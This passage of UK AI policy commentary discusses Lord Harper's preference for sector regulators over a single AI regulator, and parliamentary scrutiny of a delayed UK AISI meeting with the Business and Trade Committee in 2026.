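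Lord Harper, who served in the previous government, doesn't want a single AI regulator. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), he praised the UK AISI but wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and weigh them against growth and innovation. That works reasonably well for a biased hiring tool or a misleading advert, where a regulator already knows the industry, but not for an unreleased model that can attack computer networks, because none of those regulators has a legal right to examine it.

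If the institute had legal powers, Parliament would also need to scrutinise it more closely. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the UK AISI. Almost two months later the meeting was still unconfirmed, and in September the committee's members wrote to de Zoete to press for a date. The delay can perhaps be forgiven in a research team whose own test had gone wrong that summer, but MPs could not accept it from a body that decided whether a company may release a model.
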